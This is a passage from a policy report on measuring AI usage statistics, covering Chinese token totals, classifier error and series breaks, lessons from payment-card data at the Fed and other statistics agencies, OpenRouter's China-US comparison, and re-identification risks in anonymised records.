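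Measuring use by spending leaves out free use and overstates use by those who pay the highest prices. CAICT converted companies' pricing schemes to a common basis and found that the average price of Chinese models rose from 6.8 yuan in the second half of 2025 to 13.46 yuan in 2026. The average for typical foreign models was about 117.8 yuan. A firm that switched from an average foreign model to an average Chinese one would spend 89 percent less for the same number of tokens.

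Different users of the statistics need different units. Someone forecasting electricity demand needs tokens processed, including reread text. A labor economist needs to know how many people in an occupation use AI and for what, and a national accountant needs spending. An agency could reasonably ask each company for all five counts from the same month of logs, with separate totals for requests from people and from software.

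### China's token count

China's National Data Administration, a government agency set up in 2023, publishes a national total in tokens. *The People's Republic of Data* (2026), a brief from the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, describes the agency as handling the commercial and development side of data policy. The agency therefore promotes the industry it measures.

中国城市报 reports that daily use rose from around 100 billion tokens in early 2024 to 140 trillion in March 2026. Most of the increase came in 2025. CnTechPost's *China's 2025 AI token usage hits 21.1 quadrillion amid exponential growth* (2026) reports that daily use rose from over 1 trillion tokens in January to 100 trillion in December, citing the administration's survey report for that year.

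The figures for 2025 do not fit together well. A total of 21.1 quadrillion tokens for the year averages 58 trillion a day. If daily use had grown exponentially from 1 trillion to 100 trillion, the average would have been (100 − 1)/ln(100), or about 21 trillion a day, and the yearly total less than 8 quadrillion. Even linear growth would give only about 18 quadrillion. The published total is possible if use rose sharply early in the year and then slowed, but that is not exponential growth. Or the total may include use that the daily figures leave out.

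Published figures for China's daily AI token use in June 2026 differ widely. TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) reported in August that it was above 500 trillion, and CAICT gave a figure of about 500 trillion on October 23. Eight days later the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), also an institute under the industry ministry, put it at over 175 trillion, according to IT之家's *工信部赛迪研究院：我国人工智能推理数据量首超训练数据量，截至6月日均词元调用量超175万亿* (2026).

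In the official series, use grew by about 12 percent a month between December and March. CCID's figure implies that it grew by 25 percent between March and June, or about 8 percent a month, while CAICT's implies growth of more than 50 percent a month. CCID's figure therefore fits the earlier trend better, though a burst of agent use could have caused a jump.

CAICT may be using a different series. It describes June use as nearly four times December's, which puts December above 125 trillion tokens a day instead of 100 trillion. Use would then have grown by only about 12 percent from December to March, but a deputy head of the National Bureau of Statistics put the increase at more than 40 percent, according to TechNode (2026).

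Neither 澎湃新闻 nor IT之家 gives a method for the June totals. CAICT's report covers the speed, price and reliability of AI services, which don't show how many customers a service has. The two institutes may differ on whether to count reread text, foreign customers of Chinese companies, or models that firms run on their own servers. Rereading alone could easily produce a threefold gap, but no public evidence shows that it did.

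The National Data Administration's daily figures have the same problem. Its rules for the national data survey, *全国数据资源统计调查制度* (国家数据局, 2025), require an annual return for January to December by the end of the following February. The survey covers only mainland China. Software and technology firms must report if they earn at least 20 million yuan a year from their main business and spend at least 10 percent of that on developing data technology. The forms collect the number of large models a firm has and how many times a week people use them, but they have no line for tokens. The administration may have added one for the 2025 returns. Even so, an annual survey could not have produced a figure for March 2026 that same month, so the daily figures must come from another source, which the administration has not disclosed.

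The National Bureau of Statistics does not appear to collect token counts either. It asks firms which of seven AI technologies they use, for which business functions, and how they obtained the software, according to the 2025 digital economy forms reproduced in 北京市统计局's *数字经济统计监测制度* (2026). The bureau's deputy head was probably repeating another agency's number when he quoted the token total.

It is clearer what the total measures than how anyone collects it. IT之家 also cites an official estimate of more than 700 million generative AI users in China. Dividing even the lower June figure by 700 million gives 250,000 tokens per user per day, or several hundred pages of text. Most of those tokens must come from software and repeated processing of the same text, so the total can rise sharply without many more people using AI. For example, Tencent reported 68 times as many token calls for its Hunyuan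 3 model as for Hunyuan 2 in its first week, according to TechNode, but that does not imply 68 times as many users.

Usage figures can also be incomplete. 证券日报's *中国AI大模型词元调用量连续稳居全球首位* (2026) ranks Chinese models first in the world by token use, based on traffic through OpenRouter, a service that lets developers reach many companies' models from one account. That traffic includes only the requests that developers choose to send through OpenRouter, so it leaves out all use of ChatGPT's own app, for example.

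### Normalized token equivalents

Makridis and Brynjolfsson propose a US index of how intensively each industry and region uses generative AI. AI companies already meter the tokens or queries they process. Under the proposal, each company would convert its counts into a common unit, normalized token equivalents (NTEs), add them up by the customer's industry and location, and report the totals without identifying anyone. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would write the rules for measuring and reporting tokens. The index would also draw on surveys. The Brookings article compares it to the Atlanta Fed's GDP forecast, which is updated as new data arrive.

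The main advantage is that businesses would not have to fill in another form. A company's total in NTEs would be the sum of each kind of use multiplied by its conversion rate. The difficulty is setting these rates, and the article does not say how to do it.

Ordinary text is the easiest case. Each company's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, works differently, so the same report might come to 1,000 tokens at one company and 1,300 at another. NIST could publish a standard set of texts for every company to run through its tokenizer. If company B's tokenizer produces 1.3 times as many tokens as a standard tokenizer, B would divide its counts by 1.3. The ratio will vary with the kind of text. It might be 1.1 for English and 1.8 for Hindi or computer code, so B would need a separate ratio for each and an estimate of how much of each it handles, which is tedious but feasible.

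Hidden reasoning is harder to count consistently. Many models generate a lot of reasoning tokens before they answer, and the company bills for them even when the user sees only the answer or a summary. Suppose a reply has 300 visible tokens and 6,000 reasoning tokens. One company might count 300 and another 6,300. Both counts are defensible, since the customer wanted the 300 tokens but the company had to compute all 6,300. A standard could settle this by requiring companies to report new input, reread input, reasoning and visible output separately.

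Images have no natural rate, and the article gives none, though it says that NTEs could cover image tools. The rate could be based on price. If an image costs 4 cents and text costs $10 per million tokens, the image counts as 4,000 NTEs. But if the price of text halves, the image counts as 8,000, and measured AI use rises even though people have made no more images. The rate could also be based on computing power, but that varies with the hardware and the model, and companies rarely disclose it.

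Efficiency gains affect the meaning of the whole index. If a new version of an agent fixes a program with half as many tokens, the customer gets the same result but the index falls. Makridis and Brynjolfsson recognize a similar problem in GDP, where a model can become twice as useful at the same recorded cost without raising official output. Their own index would have this problem too. Relatedly, 欧阳 and 黄 (2026) argue in *词元(Token)经济的内涵特征、基本规律与发展策略* that the value users get from each token differs sharply between applications.

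How much this matters depends on the purpose. One use the article suggests is forecasting demand for electricity and data centers. Tokens are a reasonable guide there if someone also tracks the energy each token takes. Another is early warning of job losses, for example in legal services. The index would show the same surge in a law firm's tokens whether AI was doing the work of junior lawyers or the firm had bought a tool that rereads a whole case file at every step.

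The reporting standard is more valuable than the single unit. If every company reported the same four lines for text and a count of images, economists could choose weights to suit their question and change them later. Outsiders could not recover those separate figures from a combined total in NTEs.

### Sorting conversations into tasks

With a shared unit, companies could compare how much people use AI, but they also need a shared list of what people use it for. O*NET is the obvious choice because OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft already use it. It lists the tasks in each occupation and groups similar tasks from different occupations into broader work activities.

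Anthropic matches conversations to individual O*NET tasks, while the finest labels in OpenAI's Signals are O*NET's "intermediate work activities," a few hundred broader categories. An agency could use O*NET's links between the two to convert Anthropic's tasks into OpenAI's categories. Where O*NET links one task to several activities, the agency would need a rule, such as dividing the conversation equally among them. The agency could not convert in the other direction, because a label for a broad activity does not identify the task.

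Even if companies use the same list of categories at the same level of detail, they can apply it differently. Planning a family vacation resembles the work of a travel agent, so a company that assigns O*NET labels to all conversations will report heavy AI use in travel agents' tasks, and a company that labels only work conversations will report much less. Companies can also differ in how they label conversations that involve several tasks. If a user asks for a job advertisement and then for a comparison of salaries, a company that allows one label per conversation has to drop one of the tasks, while a company that allows two will publish shares that add up to more than 100 percent. Microsoft takes a third approach and labels the user's goal and the AI's action separately.

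O*NET labels also describe the work without identifying the user's occupation. If a nurse asks a chatbot to tidy up a letter, the request is counted as editing, and the label doesn't show that she is a nurse. To estimate how many nurses use AI, an agency would have to ask nurses, or match usage records to a survey as Anthropic did in June 2026.

### When classifiers disagree

Two companies that agree on every definition can still get different results because their classifiers make different mistakes. Let *p* be the true share of coding messages, *a* the fraction of coding messages that the classifier labels as coding, and *b* the fraction of other messages that it labels as coding. The published share is then *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*.

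Suppose coding makes up 5 percent of messages at two companies, and each company's classifier catches 95 percent of it. If the first company's classifier also mislabels 5 percent of other messages as coding, that company will publish a coding share of 9.5 percent, almost double the true figure. If the second company's classifier mislabels only 1 percent, that company will publish 5.7 percent. The relative error is largest for rare categories, because the false positives come from a much larger pool of messages than the true cases do. If coding were 40 percent of messages, the first company would publish 41 percent, which is close enough for most purposes.

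A company that knows *a* and *b* can correct the error. The true share is (published share − *b*)/(*a* − *b*), which in the first case is (9.5 − 5)/(95 − 5), or 5 percent. To learn *a* and *b*, the company has to have people label a sample of its own traffic. OpenAI's methodology page does not give error rates even for its test on WildChat.

Simple agreement rates can also make classifiers seem more consistent than they are. If two classifiers each label 10 percent of messages as coding at random, they will still agree on 82 percent of messages, mostly ones that neither labels as coding. Statisticians account for chance agreement with kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. With the same labeling rates, 91 percent agreement gives a kappa of only 0.5.

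An agency could keep a set of hand-labeled conversations and ask each company to run its classifier on them. The results would show how the companies' labels differ on the same text. The agency would have to keep the set confidential and change it regularly, since a company could otherwise adjust its classifier to do well on those conversations.

### Several products, and AI inside other software

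Messages, tokens and dollars from different companies can be added together if every company counts them the same way. User totals can't simply be added, because many people use more than one product. If company A has 60 million users and company B has 30 million, their combined total is between 60 million, if all of B's users also use A, and 90 million, if none do. A survey can narrow this range. If it finds that 40 percent of B's users also use A, the overlap is 12 million people and the combined total is 78 million. The survey needs only one extra question, asking which products people have used in the last month, but its respondents must represent both companies' users.

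AI inside other software creates a different kind of double counting. Suppose a hospital buys a program for writing up patients' notes, and the program's maker rents an AI developer's model through a cloud platform. The program's maker, the cloud platform and the AI developer may all have a record of the same million tokens. If each reports them, the national total is three million. The simplest rule is to count tokens only at the company whose computers run the model.

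The company that runs an AI model often does not know who the final customer is. If a hospital uses the model through a software maker's product, the company's records list the software maker as the customer, so the hospital's use would count as use by the software industry. This is a serious problem for the index that Makridis and Brynjolfsson propose, which relies on customers' industry codes. The software maker does know that its customer is a hospital, so an agency would need token counts from the company that runs the model and a breakdown by industry from the larger software makers.

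Usage is even harder to measure for models that anyone can download. CAICT compared four of them, DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM and Kimi, across several platforms and found that some outside platforms ran them noticeably faster than the developers' own services did, according to 澎湃新闻. The developers have no record of what happens on those platforms. When a firm runs such a model on its own machines, neither the developer nor any platform has a record, so a survey would be the only way to learn about that use.

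### Joining an old series to a new one

Companies will keep changing their units, categories and classifiers, and usually should. A change does harm when it causes a jump in the figures that readers mistake for a real trend, as could easily have happened with the Census Bureau's rewording in November 2025. The standard remedy is to apply the old and new methods to the same month's data and use the difference to adjust the earlier figures.

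Multiplying past shares by a fixed ratio to convert them to a new unit can give impossible results. Suppose a company switches from conversations to messages, and in the overlapping month its figures match the first example. Coding is 10 percent of conversations and 53 percent of messages, a ratio of about 5.3. If coding was 20 percent of conversations a year earlier, multiplying by that ratio gives about 105 percent of messages.

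The adjustment works if the company applies it to odds, meaning coding's share divided by the share of everything else. In the overlapping month, the odds are 100 to 900 by conversation, or 0.11, and 2,000 to 1,800 by message, or 1.11. The odds by message are ten times as high because a coding conversation has ten times as many messages as a writing one. A year earlier, the odds by conversation were 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by ten gives odds of 2.5 by message, or a 71 percent share. Counting messages directly gives the same share, since 200 coding conversations with 20 messages each and 800 writing conversations with two each make 4,000 coding messages out of 5,600.

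This result depends on the assumption that conversations were as long a year earlier as they are now. If coding conversations then had only ten messages each, the true share was 56 percent, and the adjusted series overstates it by 15 points. A company can check the assumption by running both methods on several months spread over the whole period. It can join the two series if the factor stays close to ten, but should use a different factor for each period if it drifts.

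When a company changes its classifier, it needs a conversion table instead of a single factor. To build the table, the company labels one month's sample with both the old and new models and records how the messages under each old label are relabeled. Suppose the new model moves 10 percent of the old "writing" messages to "coding" and 5 percent of the old "coding" messages to "writing." An earlier month that was 60 percent writing and 40 percent coding under the old model then becomes 44 percent coding (6 points from writing and 38 from coding). The company should compare the models on samples from more than one time of year, since the new model may treat seasonal topics differently.

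When a company changes its classifier, it can relabel the conversations it still has from last year and publish a consistent series without adjustment. Survey agencies lack this option because they cannot go back and ask last year's respondents a new question. Privacy rules and users' deletions limit how far back a company can relabel.

OpenAI has most of what it needs to link its own two series. The paper and Signals both cover the 12 months from July 2024 to June 2025. According to its methodology, Signals uses the classifications developed for the paper, so sampling should be the main difference between them. OpenAI could publish both sets of shares for those months side by side. If the gap between them varied too much to correct, OpenAI should mark a break in the series and advise readers not to compare across it.

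## From a company's customers to a whole economy: lessons from payment cards

Even if every AI company counted use in the same way, each company's figures would still describe only its own customers. Statistics agencies have faced this problem with payment cards. A card processor, which passes payments between shops and banks, has records of card sales at the shops it serves, but not of cash sales or sales at other shops. Economists at central banks and statistics agencies were still able to produce national spending figures from such records, mainly because a complete official total already existed.

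### The Federal Reserve and First Data

The Census Bureau surveys about 13,000 retail firms each month. After about two weeks, it publishes a first estimate based on a smaller group of roughly 5,000. It often revises the results considerably and gives no figures for states. *From Transactions Data to Economic Statistics* (Aladangady, Aron-Dine and colleagues, 2019) explains how economists at the Federal Reserve Board, who wanted faster and more local figures, built daily estimates for the country, states and metropolitan areas from the records of First Data, which processed about $2 trillion in card payments a year.

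The Fed economists wrote the specifications, and Palantir, First Data's technology partner, ran them on the raw records and sent back totals, so the economists never saw individual transactions. Palantir withheld any estimate that came from fewer than ten merchants, or in which one merchant made more than 20 percent of the sales. Merchants could also opt out of having their data used. This was the team's third attempt in several years to turn private records into spending statistics. The economists attribute its success to a supportive company, skilled staff at the technology firm, and records that they could map to the Census categories.

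#### Grouping merchants

Every merchant that takes cards has a category code. Staff at the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which calculates US gross domestic product, had written a table that converts these codes into the industry codes used in official statistics. The Fed used the table to select stores and restaurants, excluding gas stations and building suppliers. The selected industries make up about a third of consumer spending.

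The category codes were less reliable than the table. Merchants choose their own, and a payment goes through whether or not the code is right. The code for vending machine operators, for example, included many travel sellers. Palantir dropped the merchants whose codes it judged inaccurate, which removed 13 percent of the dollar volume. AI companies that ask customers to pick an industry when they sign up can expect similar errors, because a wrong answer has no effect on the service.

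#### Handling merchants that join or leave

First Data's raw sales total could not serve as an economic statistic. It swung wildly in 2014 because the company had acquired other processing businesses, whose merchants then appeared in its records. Individual merchants also came and went, and the records did not show whether a merchant that left had closed or switched to another processor. The Census Bureau can tell the difference because it updates its sampling frame for openings and closures.

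To solve this, the Fed compared only merchants with sales in every month of a 14-month window, which for January 2017 began in December 2015. A year-over-year comparison needs 13 months of data. The extra month at the start excludes merchants that joined partway through the first of those 13 months, because a partial first month would make their sales seem to have grown.

Palantir also removed merchants that were barely active and those with extreme growth. It removed merchants that put more than 40 percent of a month's sales through on one day, because they were probably saving up transactions and sending them together. In the January 2017 window, 29.1 percent of merchants and 51.4 percent of dollar volume passed all the filters.

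Each month has its own window, so each day eventually falls in 14 different samples. The samples contain different merchants, so their totals differ. To make them comparable, the Fed multiplied each new sample by a factor that made its average equal to the previous sample's average over the 13 months they shared. If the older sample averaged $100 million a day over those months and the newer one averaged $90 million, the Fed would multiply every figure in the newer one by 100/90. It then averaged the 14 scaled figures for each day.

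The newest month has only one sample at first, so its estimate keeps changing for more than a year. Ninety percent of revisions to the first estimates of monthly growth were within about 0.8 percentage points. The Census Bureau's preliminary estimates have roughly similar errors.

The filter also discards real openings and closures. Suppose a town has 100 shops with equal sales, ten of them close, and the other 90 sell as much as before. The town's sales have fallen by 10 percent, but a sample of merchants present throughout shows no change.

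#### Scaling to the official total

After filtering, First Data's records covered 5.5 percent of national sales in the chosen industries in 2010 and 8.3 percent in 2018. Coverage in 2018 ranged from 3.7 percent in North Dakota and Iowa to 15.1 percent in Nevada. The Fed corrected for this partial, uneven coverage by benchmarking, which means adjusting a fast, partial series to match a slower, complete one. Its benchmark was the 2012 Economic Census, a count of US businesses that the Census Bureau conducts every five years. For each industry and area, the Fed set the average level of its index in 2012 equal to the Economic Census figure. It then used First Data's growth rates to estimate sales in other years.

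Suppose grocers sell $80 billion a year and restaurants $20 billion, and the processor handles $2 billion of each. Restaurant sales then rise 10 percent and grocery sales stay flat. The processor's total rises 5 percent, from $4 billion to $4.2 billion. If an agency first scales each industry to its true size, the total rises 2 percent, from $100 billion to $102 billion.

The 2 percent figure is right only if restaurants that use other processors also grew by 10 percent. Scaling corrects for the mix of industries, but it can't show whether First Data's restaurants were typical. An agency can check that at the next Economic Census.

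#### Testing against the Census series

The 12-month changes in the First Data index followed the broad movements of the Census series, and the three-month changes followed them less closely. The Census Bureau's preliminary figure for three-month growth alone explained 48 percent of the variation in its final figure (an adjusted R² of 0.48), and adding the First Data index raised this to 55 percent. Aladangady and colleagues describe the improvement as small and say the index helps most when the preliminary figure shows an unusually large change.

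One such case came during the partial government shutdown of early 2019. The Census figure for December 2018 retail sales came out a month late, on February 14, and showed an exceptionally large drop. First Data's figure had shown only a modest decline, and by mid-February its January figure pointed to a solid rebound. The Census Bureau also reported a rebound on March 11. First Data's figures therefore gave Fed policymakers a reason, almost four weeks before that report, not to treat the December drop as the start of a recession.

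The Fed economists also used the daily state figures to find that, after Hurricanes Harvey and Irma in 2017, people in the affected states made up very little of their lost spending in the following weeks. A monthly national survey could not have shown this.

### Card data in the pandemic

BEA used the same method when the pandemic began. By then the payments company Fiserv had bought First Data. *Measuring the Effects of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Consumer Spending* (Dunn, Hood and Driessen 2020) came out on April 24, about six weeks after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. Near the end of March, restaurant sales were about 70 percent below their expected level and hotel sales about 80 percent below. Sales at food stores had briefly doubled as people stocked up. For March as a whole, the card data showed retail and restaurant sales falling by about 5 percent, close to the Census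 Bureau's advance estimate for similar categories.

Dunn and colleagues also report a 98 percent correlation between the card series and the official retail series, using data that were not seasonally adjusted. Sales rise every December and fall every January in almost any source, so two series can be highly correlated even if only one of them shows the economy growing.

The apparent fit between private data and official statistics also depends on the period. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago combines eight weekly indicators, including card transactions and visits to shops, into an early estimate of Census retail sales, and releases its final figure for each month a day before the Census Bureau's. Monthly changes in the Census series and in data from Consumer Edge, one of the suppliers, have a correlation of 0.89 over the full period but 0.54 without 2020. Seven of the eight sources fit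 worse without that year. The collapse and recovery of 2020 were so large that nearly every source recorded them, but the sources are much weaker guides in ordinary months.

BEA's series probably understated the collapse. Businesses that shut down dropped out of the sample, and shoppers who switched from cash to cards raised card sales relative to total sales. BEA (2024) warns about both problems and calls the estimates a complement to its official data, not a substitute. It last updated them on May 7, 2024. Card data was still useful inside the agency, which noted in its 2020 slides on the project that timely data already helped inform its monthly and quarterly estimates.

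### Card series in use today

Australia has gone furthest in replacing a survey with card data. In July 2025 the Australian Bureau of Statistics (ABS) stopped publishing its monthly retail trade figures, which came from a business survey. Its main monthly measure of consumer spending is now an indicator built largely from bank card records. *Interpreting the Monthly Household Spending Indicator* (Becker and Hanysz, 2025) reports that 3,400 businesses no longer have to fill in a form each month. The indicator covers just over 60 percent of household consumption, compared with about 32 percent for the old series.

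Participating banks send totals to the ABS that contain no information about individuals. The ABS must then convert spending by type of shop into spending by type of product. For supermarkets it uses the chains' own sales records, which show that food made up 77 to 78 percent of sales in 2024. For most other shops it relies on proportions from a 2012–13 survey, so it still counts 1.3 percent of spending at liquor stores as food.

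The ABS's *Monthly Household Spending Indicator methodology* (2026) describes two further corrections. The agency adjusts for cash by combining ATM withdrawal data with a survey of how people pay at different kinds of shop. It also benchmarks the series so that annual totals match household consumption in the national accounts, while preserving monthly growth rates as far as possible. The indicator omits rent, electricity, communications, education and insurance, because people often pay for these without a card and no good monthly source exists.

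The ABS now has fewer independent ways to check the card data. It has also been replacing the retail survey with bank data in its quarterly national accounts. Becker and Hanysz report that the monthly and quarterly figures for clothing have agreed especially well since early 2024, when the quarterly figures began to use bank data too. Two series with the same source should agree, so their agreement is weak evidence that the source is accurate.

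In the United Kingdom, as with First Data's acquisitions, a change in how companies moved money looked like a change in the economy. From January 2021 the Office for National Statistics (ONS) published a weekly index that the Bank of England calculated from card payments passing through CHAPS, the UK's high-value payment system. The index fell unexpectedly in late 2024 because, according to the Bank's *UK spending on credit and debit cards*, card processors were sending fewer payments through CHAPS. The Bank suspended the series that December and ended it in April 2025.

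The ONS still lists a 2026 edition of indices based on debit card spending by customers of Revolut, a financial technology company, and labels them "official statistics in development." It also receives data that Visa has already aggregated and anonymised. ONS statisticians are investigating whether these data can measure online purchases, including those from foreign sellers, that household surveys and trade statistics miss.

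These agencies work with companies that agreed to share totals. Attempts to obtain detailed transaction records in Norway and Canada led to disputes.

### Reweighting a payment firm's clients

The Fed estimated how much people spend. To estimate the share of firms that buy AI, an agency would use reweighting, which counts each group of clients in proportion to its share of the economy rather than its share of the company's records.

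Suppose technology firms make up 60 percent of a payment firm's clients but only 10 percent of all firms in the economy. If 80 percent of the technology clients and 20 percent of the other clients buy AI, the share among all clients is 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 20, or 56 percent. Reweighting the clients to match the economy gives 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 20, or 26 percent. Each technology client now counts as one-sixth of a firm, because technology firms are six times as common among the clients as in the economy, and each other client counts as 2.25 firms.

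Reweighting also removes false trends. If the payment firm signs up enough technology firms to make them 70 percent of its clients, the raw share rises to 62 percent even though no firm has changed its behavior. The reweighted share stays at 26 percent. Goldschlag notes that Ramp's index would need the same reweighting before it could show national trends.

The 26 percent is correct only if the payment firm's clients resemble other firms in the same group. A bakery that uses a financial technology company to manage its expenses may be keener on software than the average bakery. If only 10 percent of non-technology firms across the economy buy AI, the true share is 17 percent, and weighting by industry won't reveal the error. Weighting by size and age as well would help, but it can't correct for traits that nobody has recorded.

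Reweighting also cannot make up for groups missing from the data. If the payment firm has no farms among its clients, an agency must either leave farms out or assume that they behave like some other group.

Weighting also makes estimates less precise. In the example, the 400 non-technology clients determine most of the weighted result, so the 1,000 clients give about as much precision as a balanced sample of 490. This figure is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. If only 40 of the 1,000 clients were outside technology, each would count as 22.5 firms, and a few unusual ones could move the national figure by several points.

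Finally, the agency needs a source for the weights. In the example, it had to know that technology firms are 10 percent of all firms. The Business Register supplies these proportions by industry, size and location. Aladangady and colleagues had no established method for reweighting First Data's merchants the way the Census Bureau weights its survey, which is one reason they relied on filtering and benchmarking.

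### Why AI use is harder to scale up

An AI company would have trouble with almost every step the Fed took. The most serious problem is that no complete count of AI use exists. The Fed could calculate First Data's coverage of Nevada restaurants and correct for it because the Economic Census recorded what all of them sold in 2012. An AI company that processes a trillion tokens a day can't tell whether that is 5 percent or 30 percent of national use.

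Surveys can provide partial benchmarks. The Census Bureau estimates the share of firms that use AI, though only one in ten of the firms it surveys reply, and household surveys estimate the share of workers who use it. Neither measures total messages or tokens. The Census Bureau's Annual Integrated Economic Survey may eventually provide a total for business spending. Goldschlag notes that its 2025 round is set to ask firms in many industries what they spend on AI. Only the data for 2023 were available by mid-2026, so at that pace the answers for 2025 would not appear before the second half of 2027. They would also leave out free use and households.

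The Fed's method for handling shops that join or leave does not suit AI data well either. In retail, most of the year-to-year change in sales comes from shops that were open in both years, so the Fed lost little by ignoring new ones in normal times. With AI, the arrival of new users is much of what agencies want to measure. A company that tracked only people who had used its chatbot in each of the past 14 months could tell whether regular users were sending more messages, but it would miss adoption entirely.

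Customers also split their AI use among companies, whereas a merchant that signs up with Fiserv usually runs all its card transactions through Fiserv's system. A programmer may use Claude in the morning and ChatGPT in the afternoon. If that person's Claude use falls by half, Anthropic can't tell whether they are using AI less or a competitor more. Data from all the large AI companies would remove much of the uncertainty, but only if someone could match the same customer across companies.

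### The OpenRouter comparison

A widely reported comparison of China and the United States skips all of these steps. It uses weekly token totals from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. *How China overtook the US in AI token usage* (Yang, 2026) reports that OpenRouter handled 27 trillion tokens in the week of March 30 to April 5, 2026, of which Chinese models accounted for 12.96 trillion and US models for 3.03 trillion. Yang, a professor of strategy at the business school CEIBS, says this was the fifth week in a row that China led.

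News reports no longer even name the source. EconoTimes' *China's AI Models Record 165.94 Trillion Token Calls as Global Volume Rises* (2026) gives 165.94 trillion for Chinese models and 13.94 trillion for US models in the week of November 23 to 29. It calls the 252 trillion total "global AI model call volume" without saying who counted it. The format suggests that these are also OpenRouter figures.

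Figures in Yang's own article undermine the headline. Google processed about 14 trillion tokens a day through its API in the last quarter of 2025, as many in one day as the November comparison gives for all US models in a week. OpenAI processed about 8.6 trillion a day through its API in October 2025. The comparison also misses most Chinese use. Chinese models on OpenRouter handled less than 2 trillion tokens a day, while the official total for China in March was about 140 trillion a day. ByteDance reported more than 120 trillion a day for its Doubao model alone.

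Even with these totals, scaling would be difficult because the developers who use OpenRouter are unusual. One reason to use the service is to switch easily between models and find a cheap one that works, which favors low-priced Chinese models. A firm with a contract for a single US model has less reason to use it. Programming tasks make up more than half of OpenRouter's traffic, according to the company's joint study with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

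The totals also group tokens by the model's country of origin, so a Californian startup that runs a Chinese model adds to the Chinese total. Headlines about China overtaking the United States suggest that the totals are grouped by the user's country. OpenRouter's chief operating officer told an interviewer that US companies' agents use Chinese models disproportionately.

The November figures also leave 72 trillion of the 252 trillion total unassigned, since the Chinese and US totals add up to about 180 trillion. EconoTimes does not explain the remainder, which may include models from other countries and unclassified smaller models. China's lead would shrink from 11.9 times to 1.9 times if all of the remainder belonged to US models, and grow to 17 times if all of it belonged to Chinese models.

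OpenRouter's figures are good evidence about which models developers on its platform choose, and they show that Chinese models have become popular there. They don't measure which country uses more AI.

### Matching customer lists to the business register

To measure business use, an agency could avoid most of the guesswork by finding out which firms are customers, as Goldschlag proposes. The agencies have done something similar with patents by matching the businesses named in patent records to data on all nonfarm employers.

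Each AI company would first send the Census Bureau a list of its business customers, ideally with what each one bought. The Bureau would match the names and addresses to its Business Register to find each matched firm's industry, size, age and location. It would combine the lists and count each firm once. It could then link the firms to the records behind the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, a Census series on hiring, departures and pay that uses state unemployment insurance data. The Bureau would release only totals.

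Suppose one AI company has 400,000 business customers and another has 350,000, and 200,000 firms appear on both lists. Together the lists contain 550,000 different firms, so 9.2 percent of the about six million employer firms in the register buy from at least one of the two companies. The agency would no longer need to reweight, since it would be counting customers among all firms instead of estimating from a sample.

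The agency could publish results by size of purchase, separating firms with one subscription from those that spend millions. It could also compare hiring at buyers and non-buyers without depending on private payroll processors such as ADP. This comparison would cover far more firms than a survey, but it would not prove that AI caused any difference, because firms that buy AI may already have been growing faster.

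Matched lists could also improve the Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The Bureau knows which sampled firms did not reply, but not whether those firms use AI. If it found from the lists that 15 percent of respondents and 8 percent of nonrespondents were customers, it would have its first direct evidence that the survey overstates adoption, and it could adjust the weights.

Matching would also introduce errors. Firms trade under several names, and a customer list might contain only a billing address or the email of whoever signed up. If the Bureau failed to match 15 percent of the 550,000 firms, it would wrongly count them as non-buyers, and the estimate would fall from 9.2 to 7.8 percent. It would also miscount firms that buy only from an AI company that refuses to share its list. Firms that get AI through a cloud platform or inside other software may not appear on any list, and neither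 would firms whose employees pay for their own accounts.

Industry codes are another obstacle. Goldschlag points out that agencies assign them to establishments, meaning single locations, while an AI company may know its customer only as a firm. One AI contract might cover a hotel group's head office, 50 hotels and a laundry. The Bureau could divide the spending among them by number of employees, but the laundry would then appear to use AI even if only the head office did. AI companies probably lack the information to assign the codes themselves. The Bureau has it, which is a reason to do the matching there.

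The largest difference from the patent project is that patent records are public, while customer lists are valuable secrets. An AI company would want assurance that no competitor, tax inspector or regulator could see its list. US confidentiality law already limits the agencies to statistical uses, but Goldschlag cautions that some of the improvements in the review would require changes to data-sharing rules and some would need more money. The workforce data also come out about three quarters late, so the first comparison of hiring would describe the previous year.

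Agencies could start without any AI company's help. Goldschlag also recommends linking survey answers about AI use to the same employment records, which the Census Bureau already holds. That would show how hiring differs between firms that report using AI and firms that report not using it, but only among firms that answered the survey.

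## Publishing tables without exposing users: differential privacy

Matched customer lists and usage records would let agencies publish tables of AI use by industry, occupation and county. More detailed tables are more likely to reveal what one person did, which can be sensitive because people ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and trouble at work. Outsiders have got around the obvious precautions of removing names and hiding small numbers. Differential privacy, which adds random noise to published figures, gives a stronger guarantee but makes small numbers unreliable.

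### Why removing names fails

In 2014 New York City's taxi commission released records of more than 173 million trips in response to a freedom of information request. It had replaced each driver's license number and taxi number with a code made by MD5, a public formula that always turns the same input into the same string. Reversing the formula is hard if the input could be anything, but New York has only about 22 million possible license and taxi numbers. Pandurangan, a former Google engineer, ran all of them through MD5 in under two minutes and decoded the whole dataset within an hour. The city publishes the name attached to each license number, so anyone could then work out a driver's gross income and perhaps where the driver lived.

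Random codes would have prevented that mistake, but they would not have protected the passengers, whose names and numbers were never in the data. Gawker's *Public NYC Taxicab Database Lets You See How Celebrities Tip* matched timestamped photographs of celebrities with cabs to the trip records, which gave the drop-off point, fare and tip. Less precise locations and times would not have been enough either. Todd Schneider's *40% of NYC Taxi Trips are Uniquely Identified* (2015) replaced exact coordinates with census tracts, which are areas of a few thousand residents, and exact times with the hour of pickup, and 40% of trips were still unique.

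People are even easier to pick out when the data link their records over time. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research Using Mobile Phone Location Data* found that four points in place and time were enough to single out nearly 75 percent of users in phone records from Shenzhen. *Unique in the shopping mall* examined three months of card purchases by 1.1 million people and found that four points identified 90 percent of them, and that knowing the price of a purchase raised the risk further. Large datasets don't remove this risk. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* puts it at 22 percent or more, above the 5 percent that the UN's Centre for Humanitarian Data treats as the acceptable limit.

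AI companies' logs contain the same kind of trail, since each message has a time and an approximate location. Suppose a company replaced account names with random codes and gave the logs to researchers. A researcher who knew four times when a colleague had used the chatbot could probably find that colleague's code, and then every other message the colleague had sent. The messages may also contain names, employers and addresses.

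### Minimum group sizes and subtraction

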